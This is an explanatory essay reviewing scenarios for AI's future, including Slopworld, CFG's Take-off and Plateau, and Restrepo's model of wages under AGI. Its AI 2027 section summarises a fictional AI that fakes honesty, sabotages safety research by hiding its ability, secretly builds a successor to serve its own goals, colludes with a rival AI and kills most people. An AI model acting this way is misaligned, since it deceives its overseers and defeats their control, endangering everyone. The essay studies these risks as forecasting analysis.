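# Scenarios for AI and human society: superhuman AI, human deskilling and stalled progress

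## The three kinds of scenario and the terms they use

Writers on the long-run relationship between people and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly describe one of three futures. In the superhuman-AI future, machines surpass people at nearly everything and the economy no longer needs human work. In the lost-skill future, people hand so much of their thinking to AI that they lose skills, and eventually the ability to tell a real expert from someone who only sounds like one. In the stalled-progress future, AI improves little further and has less effect than its builders and investors expected.

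The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has written scenarios that illustrate two of these. In Take-off, a scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, two rival companies have almost fully automated their own research by the summer of 2028. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations. People still hold the leadership posts, but in practice they approve what the AI recommends because they have learned over the previous year that it is nearly always right.

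CFG's scenario for stalled progress is called Plateau. In 2027 FrontierAI, a fictional leading AI company, bets its lead on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. The resulting system plans a little better and fails a little less often. AI stocks crash, start-ups fold, and doctors who diagnose with AI learn to cross-check its advice. By 2029 people increasingly see AI as just another tool.

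Lost skill might look like a hospital where AI has read the scans for fifteen years. The senior radiologists have not read one unaided for a decade, and the younger ones never have. When the system begins to miss an unusual kind of tumour, the staff don't notice because they lack the skill to read scans themselves. Two longer stories describe such futures in detail, *AI 2027* for superhuman AI and *Slopworld* for lost skill.

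### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work humans do, though definitions vary in how much they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as AGI once it does most such work at human level or better. Language models drafted most of this review, which comes from the American research organisation RAND, and staff checked it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, requires only median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks.

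The choice between "most" and "all" determines whether any jobs are left for people. Wording also moves forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Automating labour takes adoption as well as ability, which explains part of the gap, but 69 years seems too long for adoption alone to explain.

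Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Even the strongest chess program does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a system to outperform thousands of human experts working together for years.

Compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems. Much of the dispute between people who expect superhuman AI and people who expect a stall is about how much more capable AI will become with more compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective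 compute". If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, capability rises one step a year. Nobody knows which of these relationships holds, or whether the true one lies somewhere between them.

A fizzle is a future in which AI's total effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution.

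Deskilling happens when a person or profession loses a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Never-skilling happens when newcomers don't acquire the skill because AI does the work through which they would have learned it. In the imagined hospital, the senior radiologists are deskilled and the younger ones never-skilled. Deskilled people may relearn the skill and teach it to others, but a profession that never acquired it has no teachers.

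The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. Owners of capital, land and other assets receive the rest. If machines could do everything, the labour share might fall towards zero even as total income rose sharply, which is one reason economists write about superhuman AI.

### Five worlds, and what they leave out

In their April 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sorted AI's possible futures by whether AI fizzles and, if it doesn't, whether civilisation recognisably continues. They split each answer about civilisation into a good and a bad version, which makes five worlds including the one where AI fizzles.

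In AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, whose potential once seemed limitless but is still mostly unrealised decades later. Many would argue that the reasons are more political than technical. Aaronson and Barak add that AI could also stall for economic reasons, if the data and computation needed for reliable performance become so expensive that humans remain more cost-effective for most jobs.

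Futurama and AI-Dystopia share their technical assumptions. In both, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one and does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but remains a tool. In Futurama, the result is less poverty and wider access to healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, it is mass surveillance, job losses that enrich a tiny elite, entrenched inequality, and the loss of an old protection against oppression, the human ability to refuse or subvert orders. Aaronson and Barak concede that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

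Singularia and Paperclipalypse are scenarios in which AI improves itself without needing human data, hardware or energy. In Singularia, these AIs behave like benevolent gods and provide unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent, and humans go extinct. Paperclipalypse is named after a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Two worlds in the list are about superhuman AI, one is about stalled progress, and none is about lost skill. Futurama comes closest because AI takes over so much expert work there, but Aaronson and Barak picture people getting used to this as they got used to losing at chess, and do not ask who could still do the work unaided. Their list of harms under AI-Dystopia also omits lost skill. The opening question about a fizzle obscures the possibility that AI becomes good enough to stop people practising but remains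 too weak to replace the experts they would have become. Judged only by its economic effect, that outcome could count as AI-Fizzle, where Aaronson and Barak expect AI to do limited harm.

They could answer that lost skill is a form of one of the existing worlds. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the cyborgs were, Aaronson placed them in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. Lost skill could be classified the same way, but the label would then indicate only whether one minds the loss.

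Another commenter, Daniel Paleka, objected that Aaronson and Barak classify outcomes rather than the worlds that produce them. He argued that their choice of very different examples makes the categories look well separated, even though two worlds that differ by one person's single decision might have quite different outcomes. He added that such a list gives people nothing to act on. Aaronson told another commenter that the worlds are points on a continuum, so an extreme enough Futurama is effectively Singularia.

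Paleka's complaint about action goes too far, because Aaronson and Barak derive different policies from different worlds. They suggest antitrust and open-science rules to keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, and say that preventing Paperclipalypse might require nothing less than a worldwide halt with military enforcement. Paleka's complaint about causes is more justified. Apart from the remarks on cost in AI-Fizzle and on self-sufficient AI in Singularia, the post gives readers few signs for telling which world is coming.

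### Sorting by cause and by belief

Later classifications focus more on causes. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) distinguishes exponential growth, steady-state growth and stagnation by comparing how fast innovations and bottlenecks grow. Stagnation occurs when bottlenecks grow faster, because problems become more numerous and harder as the world grows more complex.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they believe. Adherents of the dominance doctrine believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic power. Adherents of the extinction doctrine believe that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether anyone will learn to control it in time.

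Everyone else falls under the replacement doctrine, the view that AI takes over human tasks without overturning the basic order of economies and states. This groups people who expect modest automation with people who expect machines to do nearly all work, although the two outcomes would affect wages very differently. The breadth of the category may reflect the perspective of Amadori and colleagues, who work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They read the debate with national and global security in mind. Lost skill is not a separate doctrine here either, but it resembles one of their routes to losing control, in which organisations delegate more and more decisions to AI until humanity has gradually handed over control.

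CFG uses two variables, neither of which concerns human skill. The first is whether automated AI research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress flattens out. The second is whether a single dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced AI. CFG built five scenarios, each with two endings, from these variables and a longer list of factors behind them.

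CFG attaches explicit assumptions and dates to its scenarios, so readers can check them. Plateau assumes that companies run out of good training data, that extra computing then brings little improvement, and that capabilities have flattened by late 2026. Capabilities have instead kept improving this year, so Plateau's timing was wrong, though progress could still stall later. Genewein and colleagues include two examples among the things AI systems have already done: a proof about the breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

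The table sets the three futures side by side in their simple forms.

| | Superhuman AI | Lost skill | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Nearly all work, better than the best humans | Much expert work, fluently, with errors that users miss | Useful narrow tasks; unreliable on long or unfamiliar ones |
| What humans still contribute | Little that the economy needs, apart perhaps from care and company | Supervision, increasingly in name only | Most work, with AI as a tool |
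| What happens to human skill | People may keep it for its own sake, but it loses its price | Deskilling among the experienced, never-skilling among newcomers | Most of it survives, and checking AI becomes a skill itself |
| What could go wrong | Loss of control, mass unemployment, extinction | Errors go unnoticed, and nobody can take over when the system fails | Crashed investments, misuse of cheap AI, no plan if progress resumes |

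### How the futures can mix

These futures can overlap, and one can lead into another. Aaronson and Barak allow for both in their list. Plateau has an alternative ending in which FrontierAI's training run succeeds and progress resumes after the stall. In Take-off, people stop overruling the AI while they still formally could, a kind of deskilling on the way to superhuman AI.

A stall also need not be a fizzle, because a stall concerns what the best systems can do and a fizzle concerns AI's total effect. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that spending on compute stops growing and the best systems stop gaining new abilities. They estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload about fourfold a year. Over ten years that is a factor of 4¹⁰, or roughly a million, so a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost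 a little under $1,000. They call the result Cognitive Industrialization, in which the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity, as manufactured cloth did. The calculation assumes that recent trends last a decade, and they grant that it could be off by some orders of magnitude. This may be the worst combination for human skill, because every office would use AI that is only as reliable as today's, and no better AI would be coming to catch its mistakes.

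Superhuman AI could likewise exist for years while the economy still looks like a fizzle. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when society measurably changes. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), but opening an account is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

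### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has direct evidence about the long-run future. Weather forecasters can improve by comparing yesterday's forecast with today's rain, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can score AGI forecasters this way until AGI arrives, and a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company trying to build AGI, also conclude that no one can yet reliably forecast how quickly AI will improve or where its ceiling lies. Past growth cannot settle the matter, since an exponential curve looks the same as the early part of a curve that later flattens.

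Researchers therefore argue from indirect evidence. They write scenarios to test whether a chain of events is coherent, though a coherent story can still be unlikely. They use economic models to derive what would happen to wages and growth if machines could do certain work, but the results are only as reliable as their assumptions. They also survey experts about what they expect, though Grace and colleagues found that the answers are sensitive to how questions are worded.

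Researchers measure AI progress by testing the systems themselves, but a test becomes less useful once the leading models get similar scores. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the results hardly distinguished between them.

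Lost skill is the easiest of the three to study today, because experiments and field studies can compare people who work with AI and people who work without it. Whether results from a few months in one workplace apply to a whole society over decades is still open to argument. Data on jobs, output and business adoption show what AI has done so far, so they are most useful for judging whether it is fizzling. But a small effect is hard to interpret, because the figures can look the same for years whether AI will never matter much or firms are still learning to use it.

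## Two detailed scenarios, AI 2027 and Slopworld, and what a story can show

Two stories from the spring of 2025 start from opposite assumptions and end in disaster. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, AI becomes so capable that people lose control of it. In *Slopworld 2035*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, AI never matches human experts, but companies replace the experts with it anyway. Both come with long explanations of the trends behind them, so a reader who doubts the ending can look for a faulty step in the reasoning.

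### From automated coding to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, so OpenBrain does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. Each model also helps to build its successor, which speeds up the research further.

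In AI 2027, the speed-up in research grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with humans alone, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. By June algorithms are improving ten times as fast, but AI progress as a whole is only about five times as fast. Half of normal progress comes from extra compute, which is still growing at its usual rate, so the overall speed-up is the average of 10 and 1, or 5.5. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, make a year of algorithmic progress every week.

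The authors mark the route with four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
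| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 fits the climb in AI capabilities into the year 2027, but says it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

In AI 2027, fast progress leads to deaths only because the AI's aims differ from those of its makers and people keep using it after they have been warned. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks and a little to be honest, but where researchers cannot check the answers, the training rewards claims that merely look honest. Agent-4 comes to pursue research and influence for their own sake. The safety team then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that they had been using part of their ability to sabotage it. The evidence is inconclusive,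 and a Chinese company that caught up by using a stolen model is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

In the ending that follows this vote, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 advises senior officials, who by mid-2028 almost always accept its recommendations. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal against humanity's interests while robots build more robots. In 2030, once the AIs can survive without people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

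In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which turns out to work. Lifland said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk research, that the authors had tried to write a happy ending that would still work if the safety problem took longer than two or three months to solve, but they could not make the international politics believable. This is a useful result, though it may reflect the authors' own view of politics as much as real political obstacles.

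Neither ending is a recommendation. In July 2026 the group published a separate plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### How AI 2027 has fared so far

*AI 2027* includes dates and numbers so that people can check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress during 2025 was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for 21 months after publication would take 32 months, and the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

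Individual predictions did much better or worse than 65 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 percent. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the story.

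The overall figure also depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before averaging across categories, to keep compute from dominating. A plain average of the fifteen gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Their choice is reasonable, since the main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute. The grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was slightly faster than in a central run of the AI 2027 model but only two-thirds as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

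They raised their overall estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss. They also marked one chapter as a failure. In the story, by mid-2026 China's leaders have committed to a national AI push and started to merge the country's AI projects, and Lifland and colleagues think they would have heard if this had happened. The story's estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind has held up better, since Lifland and colleagues put the gap at about seven. By early October the AI Futures Project had published no newer grading.

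These are good results for such a specific forecast, even allowing for the fact that the AI Futures Project graded itself. But they mostly concern the part that was easier to predict. The AI Futures Project describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it largely extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The disaster depends on whether, after that, automated research accelerates itself as quickly as AI 2027 assumes, the resulting AI is hostile, and people fail to stop it. The grades so far would be the same in a world where AI advanced at the same pace but remained under control.

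### Slopworld, where mediocre AI replaces experts

Slopworld begins when a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99 percent of its architects and offers customers a chatbot. Thom, a property developer, describes the art deco apartment block he wants to the chatbot, which never tells him that an idea is bad, and gets a beautiful 3D model. Behind the chatbot, a conventional program squeezes prefabricated rooms into the requested shape. Underpaid workers in India step in when customers become frustrated, and the one remaining architect swaps the materials for cheaper ones.

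The basement is in the wrong place for the area's pipes, and the building has no boiler room. The windows overheat the flats in summer, black mould grows because the ventilation suits a drier climate, and a grand flight of steps keeps wheelchair users out. Thom still makes more money than he would have with real architects, because investors are subsidising Vastum's prices. His tenants suffer most from these faults, and a housing shortage leaves them nowhere else to go.

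So the story depends on weak incentives and lax rules as well as on faults the buyer cannot see. Thom discovers several of the faults but has little reason to care. The government has also waived nearly all regulation and liability for new buildings, except the requirement that they stay up. If tenants could sue, Vastum's designs might stop being cheap, and the first step in the story could fail to happen.

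In the story it holds. Other companies sell AI medicine, therapy and teaching on the same model. When the architects protest, people dismiss them as Luddites protecting their jobs, and a blogger shows that the average person prefers Vastum's designs. Employers favour graduates who are good at prompting, many of whom used chatbots throughout their degrees, and politicians cut funding for universities. Fewer real experts remain to correct the AI's mistakes or produce work it can learn from, so it gets worse. Aeroplanes crash and blackouts spread after companies lay off most air traffic controllers and the specialists who run the electricity market. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

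The fear of losing skills to machines is much older than chatbots. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells where a vast Machine supplies everything. They grow used to its faults, and when it breaks down, nobody understands it well enough to repair it. In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people have relied on computers for so long that they are astonished when a technician works out how to multiply on paper. Asimov's computers work well and the lost skill can be recovered, so losing a skill need not lead to collapse. Slopworld ends in collapse because its machines are also bad at their jobs and people in power keep trusting them.

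titotal collected real cases for many of the story's ingredients. Lawyers had filed court documents with material that ChatGPT had invented. A translation company had begun to send a freelance translator bad machine translations to correct at the lower proofreading rate, though correcting them took nearly as long as translating from scratch. An American eating-disorder charity had announced that a chatbot would replace its staff, and the bot then advised people to focus on losing weight. These cases support the first step, in which organisations use AI for work it cannot do. They also count somewhat against the later ones, since people caught the lawyers and the charity soon withdrew its bot. Cases that nobody caught would not have made the news, though, so examples like these cannot show how often correction fails.

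The author says the story probably won't happen. It would require better AI than existed in 2025 and a public that liked AI much more. He also expects that a backlash would bring regulation long before the end, so he had to add an oligarchy strong enough to ignore voters. He still thinks Slopworld is more likely than the usual stories of AI catastrophe, for three reasons. The AI can be far less capable, since it only has to be good enough to fool people. The scenario doesn't depend on whether AI shares human values, because a friendly and obedient system can still do a terrible job. And the danger can persist as AI improves, if people's confidence in it grows faster than its abilities.

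The second reason is sound. The first removes the most disputed technical step in stories like *AI 2027* but replaces it with several political steps that titotal himself finds hard to believe, so it is unclear whether the story as a whole becomes any likelier. The third reason matters most now, because AI has improved a great deal since he wrote.

Some of his evidence soon became dated. He pointed out that leading language models did badly on USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. A few months later, in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has since produced research mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned by Genewein and colleagues. He also noted that forecasting bots had not beaten the best humans in structured competitions. In the summer of 2025, a bot from the start-up Mantic finished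 eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, ahead of most human entrants but still behind the best.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Mathematics and coding give quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, and titotal thought AI might keep falling short in fields without these advantages. Architecture is one example, since a badly ventilated building may take years to grow mould. Slopworld could still happen in such fields. It no longer applies where AI reaches expert level, though people there might still lose their skills, as in Asimov's story, without the shoddy work that makes Slopworld dangerous.

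### What a written scenario can and cannot establish

Writing a full scenario forces an author to fill gaps that an abstract argument can skip. Titotal needed an oligarchy to stop voters from intervening, and *AI 2027* needed a rival two months behind to make carrying on seem reasonable. Readers can argue about those assumptions directly. If China were two years behind, for example, the committee would have much less reason to take the risk.

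A scenario with dates can also turn out wrong in public, as CFG's Plateau did. Kokotajlo had already taken this risk in a scenario from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He predicted American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, although the AI Futures Project grants that he got many other things wrong. One good earlier scenario is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of a reliable method, because people naturally remember the forecasters who did well. The project also invited critics to publish their own forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts instead that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving. It and AI 2027 can't both be right about self-improvement, though the two sides may disagree about what "meaningfully" means. Slopworld offers much less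 to check, since titotal did not intend it as a forecast.

A story can't establish how likely it is to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the whole story is unlikely even though each step is likely. Adding details makes a story less likely still, but easier to believe. Lifland told AXRP that the authors gave perhaps 10 or 20 percent to one detail alone, the particular goals that their AIs end up with. He also sees an advantage in concrete scenarios because they feel more real and pressing than abstract arguments. Titotal considers this effect a danger because readers of fiction suspend the disbelief they would need to judge a forecast.

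A story's ending can be more likely than the story itself, because other routes may lead to it. If three independent routes each had a 17 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one did would be a little over 40 percent. Lifland makes a similar point about the biological weapon. He thinks that once hostile AIs run everything, human defeat no longer depends on any particular method. That may well be true of the last step, but it doesn't make the earlier steps more likely.

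A scenario that leaves out everything improbable is also unrealistic. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few such surprises.

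The two stories also differ in how much harm remains if the chain of events stops partway. Most of the deaths in *AI 2027* come at the end, so a different committee vote or a better-trained Agent-4 might prevent nearly all of them. In Slopworld the harm starts with the first building. If voters restored liability after a few years, there would be no nuclear war, but tenants would still have the mould and some architects would already have left the profession.

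## An economic model in which growth no longer needs human work

People who discuss economic models of AGI often treat three separate claims as one: that growth no longer needs human work, that labour's share of income falls to zero, and that wages fall below what a person needs to live.

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a country's income rises from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year while its workers still earn $600 billion in total. The labour share drops from 60 percent to 0.06 percent, but wages have not fallen. Growth could also stop depending on workers while the labour share stayed high, if the owners of the machines spent most of their income on things they wanted people to make. In a very poor country, workers can receive most of the income and still go hungry.

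In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives the claims about growth and the labour share from two assumptions. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Restrepo discloses in the paper that he has advised the AI company Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

### The two assumptions

Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, which varies by the kind of work. Firms would then know how to automate any job but would still need compute to do it, so they may leave some jobs to people because they have better uses for the compute.

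He counts physical work too, since computers can control machines, and where necessary he treats compute as a bundle of computing capacity and energy. He also counts work that seems to need a human touch. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. On this view, the lack of a human touch only increases the compute needed for the job.

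Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply in *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, that no amount of compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. But they think growth would continue despite this exception, because AI only needs to be able to do some set of tasks that would let output grow without limit.

Restrepo's other assumption is that the world's total compute grows without limit. It rose from about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007, and he puts it at 10²¹ today. One estimate of the eventual maximum is 10⁵⁴, which is finite but far above today's level.

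Thompson and colleagues are less confident. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018, and chip components are approaching the scale of atoms. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, and Genewein and colleagues' figures suggest that the slowdown has not yet affected AI much. If it does, each increase in compute will cost proportionally more, and firms may never find it worthwhile to automate some of the work that AI can do.

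### Why machines take over all bottleneck work

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, maintaining infrastructure, science and national defence. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed, and its price stops rising, while the rest of the economy grows. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, and the work of judges and perhaps academic economists.

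He then shows that machines must eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Output can grow without limit, because the economy could spread its compute evenly over all kinds of work, and doubling the compute would then at least double what the machines produce. If only people maintained the power lines, the amount of maintenance would be fixed, because the number of people is fixed. As the economy grew, an extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable, while an extra unit of compute would not, because the economy has more compute every year. At some point the hour of maintenance would be worth more than the compute that could supply it, and firms would move compute into maintenance.

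The argument doesn't apply to supplementary work, because its value stops rising and may never reach the cost of the compute. Fortune (2026) reported that, for this reason, Restrepo expects most human work not to be automated. In the paper, he more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work, with compute going instead to problems like fusion energy and asteroid defence. His proof gives no estimate of how much work is supplementary, and he says the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

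### From multiplying to adding

While some bottleneck work still needs people, compute and labour multiply each other's effect. More machines make each worker more valuable, and a shortage of workers holds everything back. Once machines can do all of it, the two simply add up. In the case where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …)

Q is the machines' compute, L₁ is the number of people doing the first kind of work, and α₁ is the compute needed to replace one of them. A is the output per unit of compute. People count as extra compute. If people still do some supplementary work, Restrepo adds a term for it, which can't exceed the value of the compute that would replace those workers.

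A made-up economy with 100 workers shows the change. It has two kinds of work, growing food and delivering it, and its output is the square root of the product of the amount grown and the amount delivered. A unit of compute does as much as one worker on any work computers can do. Without computers, 50 people grow food and 50 deliver it, and output is 50. Then computers become able to deliver food, and the economy has 10,000 units of compute. All the workers move to growing food, and output is √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000. Finally, computers become able to grow food as well. The workers and units of compute are now interchangeable, so half of the combined 10,100 do each kind of work, and output is 5,050.

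| | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share | Output if half the workers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 25 |
| Computers only deliver | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 707 |
| Computers do both | 5,050 | 0.5 | About 1% | 5,025 |

The last column explains Restrepo's title. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". In the table, output falls by half a percent in that case. The wage column shows that the same invention that raises output fivefold cuts wages by 90 percent.

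### What a worker earns

In the long run, a worker whose skills compete with AI earns the value of the compute needed to replace her at the most compute-intensive task she can do. If that compute rents for $20 an hour, employers won't pay her more than $20, and competition between them keeps her from earning less. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise firms would have replaced them. This work may be secure, but its wages don't keep rising with the economy.

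In Restrepo's model, cheaper compute lowers the worker's wage but not what it can buy, because everything she buys comes from compute as well. If the rent on compute halves, her wage drops from $20 to $10, but anything that used to cost $20 now costs $10 too. She loses if AI improves only at her job, because replacing her then takes less compute while the things she buys cost about as much as before. She also loses if she needs something that compute can't produce, such as a place to live in a crowded city.

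### How fast the labour share could fall

Since each worker's pay can't exceed the value of the compute that would replace her, Restrepo can also calculate an upper limit on the labour share: the compute needed to replace everyone, divided by the sum of that compute and the machines' own. He bases the compute needed to replace a person on estimates of how much computing a human brain does. At 10¹⁶ operations a second per person, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. The labour share can be at most 50 percent when machine compute equals that figure, and at most 1/101, or about 1 percent, when machine compute is 100 times larger.

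Today's compute, 10²¹, is 80,000 times too small for the 50 percent mark, so the formula rules out almost nothing yet. If spending stayed constant, compute would grow only as fast as it gets cheaper, which Genewein and colleagues think is by a factor of 1.5 a year, and would take about 28 years to reach the mark. If spending also kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, compute would take eight or nine years, but annual spending would by then have risen about 2,500-fold, which is hard to imagine.

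These dates depend heavily on estimates of the brain's computing power. Restrepo gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which puts the 50 percent mark at 8,000 to 8 million times today's compute. At the slower growth rate, reaching it would take 22 to 39 years.

A more serious difficulty is that the compute in a brain may have little to do with the compute needed to do its owner's work. Korinek and Suh (2024) note in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a simple calculator needs one operation for a sum that may take a brain the equivalent of billions. If AI could do a typical person's work with 10¹³ operations a second, the labour share would have to fall to 50 percent or less once compute had grown 80-fold. If AI needed 10²⁰ to compensate for lacking a human touch, compute would have to grow 800 million-fold before that fall became unavoidable. In either case the labour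 share goes to zero if compute grows without limit, so the brain estimates affect only how long people have to prepare.

By then, nearly all income would go to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests either redistributing some of it as a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Whether people had enough to live on would depend on these policies as well as on wages.

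### Why total wages do not fall, and when they might

Restrepo's proof that AGI doesn't lower workers' total wages uses an imaginary zone without AGI. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved there and produced as people did before AGI, they would make 1 percent of what all workers earned in the old economy. The economy outside would lose what they had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If the old wages were higher than the current ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive market already maximizes total output, so total wages must be at least as high as before.

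The proof is valid, but it guarantees less than it seems to. It covers total wages, so some workers may gain while others lose, and it compares them with wages in an economy that has no compute at all. In the made-up economy, wages reach 5 but end at 0.5, exactly where they were before computers, and Restrepo's result guarantees no more than that. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem, saying it is unclear whether workers would gain from full automation starting from today's partly automated economy. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the tasks that needed the most expertise.

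The proof also fails if production needs something scarce besides compute and people. Farmers in the zone would need fields, but the AGI economy might also use those fields for data centres and solar panels. If it can pay more for the land, the farmers can't keep farming as before, and the zone no longer guarantees them their old income.

Restrepo accepts this but thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he shows that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and he points out that people own these resources too. People in general do, but a tenant who owns no land could see her wage fall and her rent rise even as the total grew.

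The reply about energy is also somewhat circular. Restrepo treats compute as a bundle that includes energy and assumes that compute grows without limit, so he has already assumed that energy won't be scarce.

### A smooth transition or a jagged one

The model's end point is clear, but the path to it depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. Restrepo works out both extremes.

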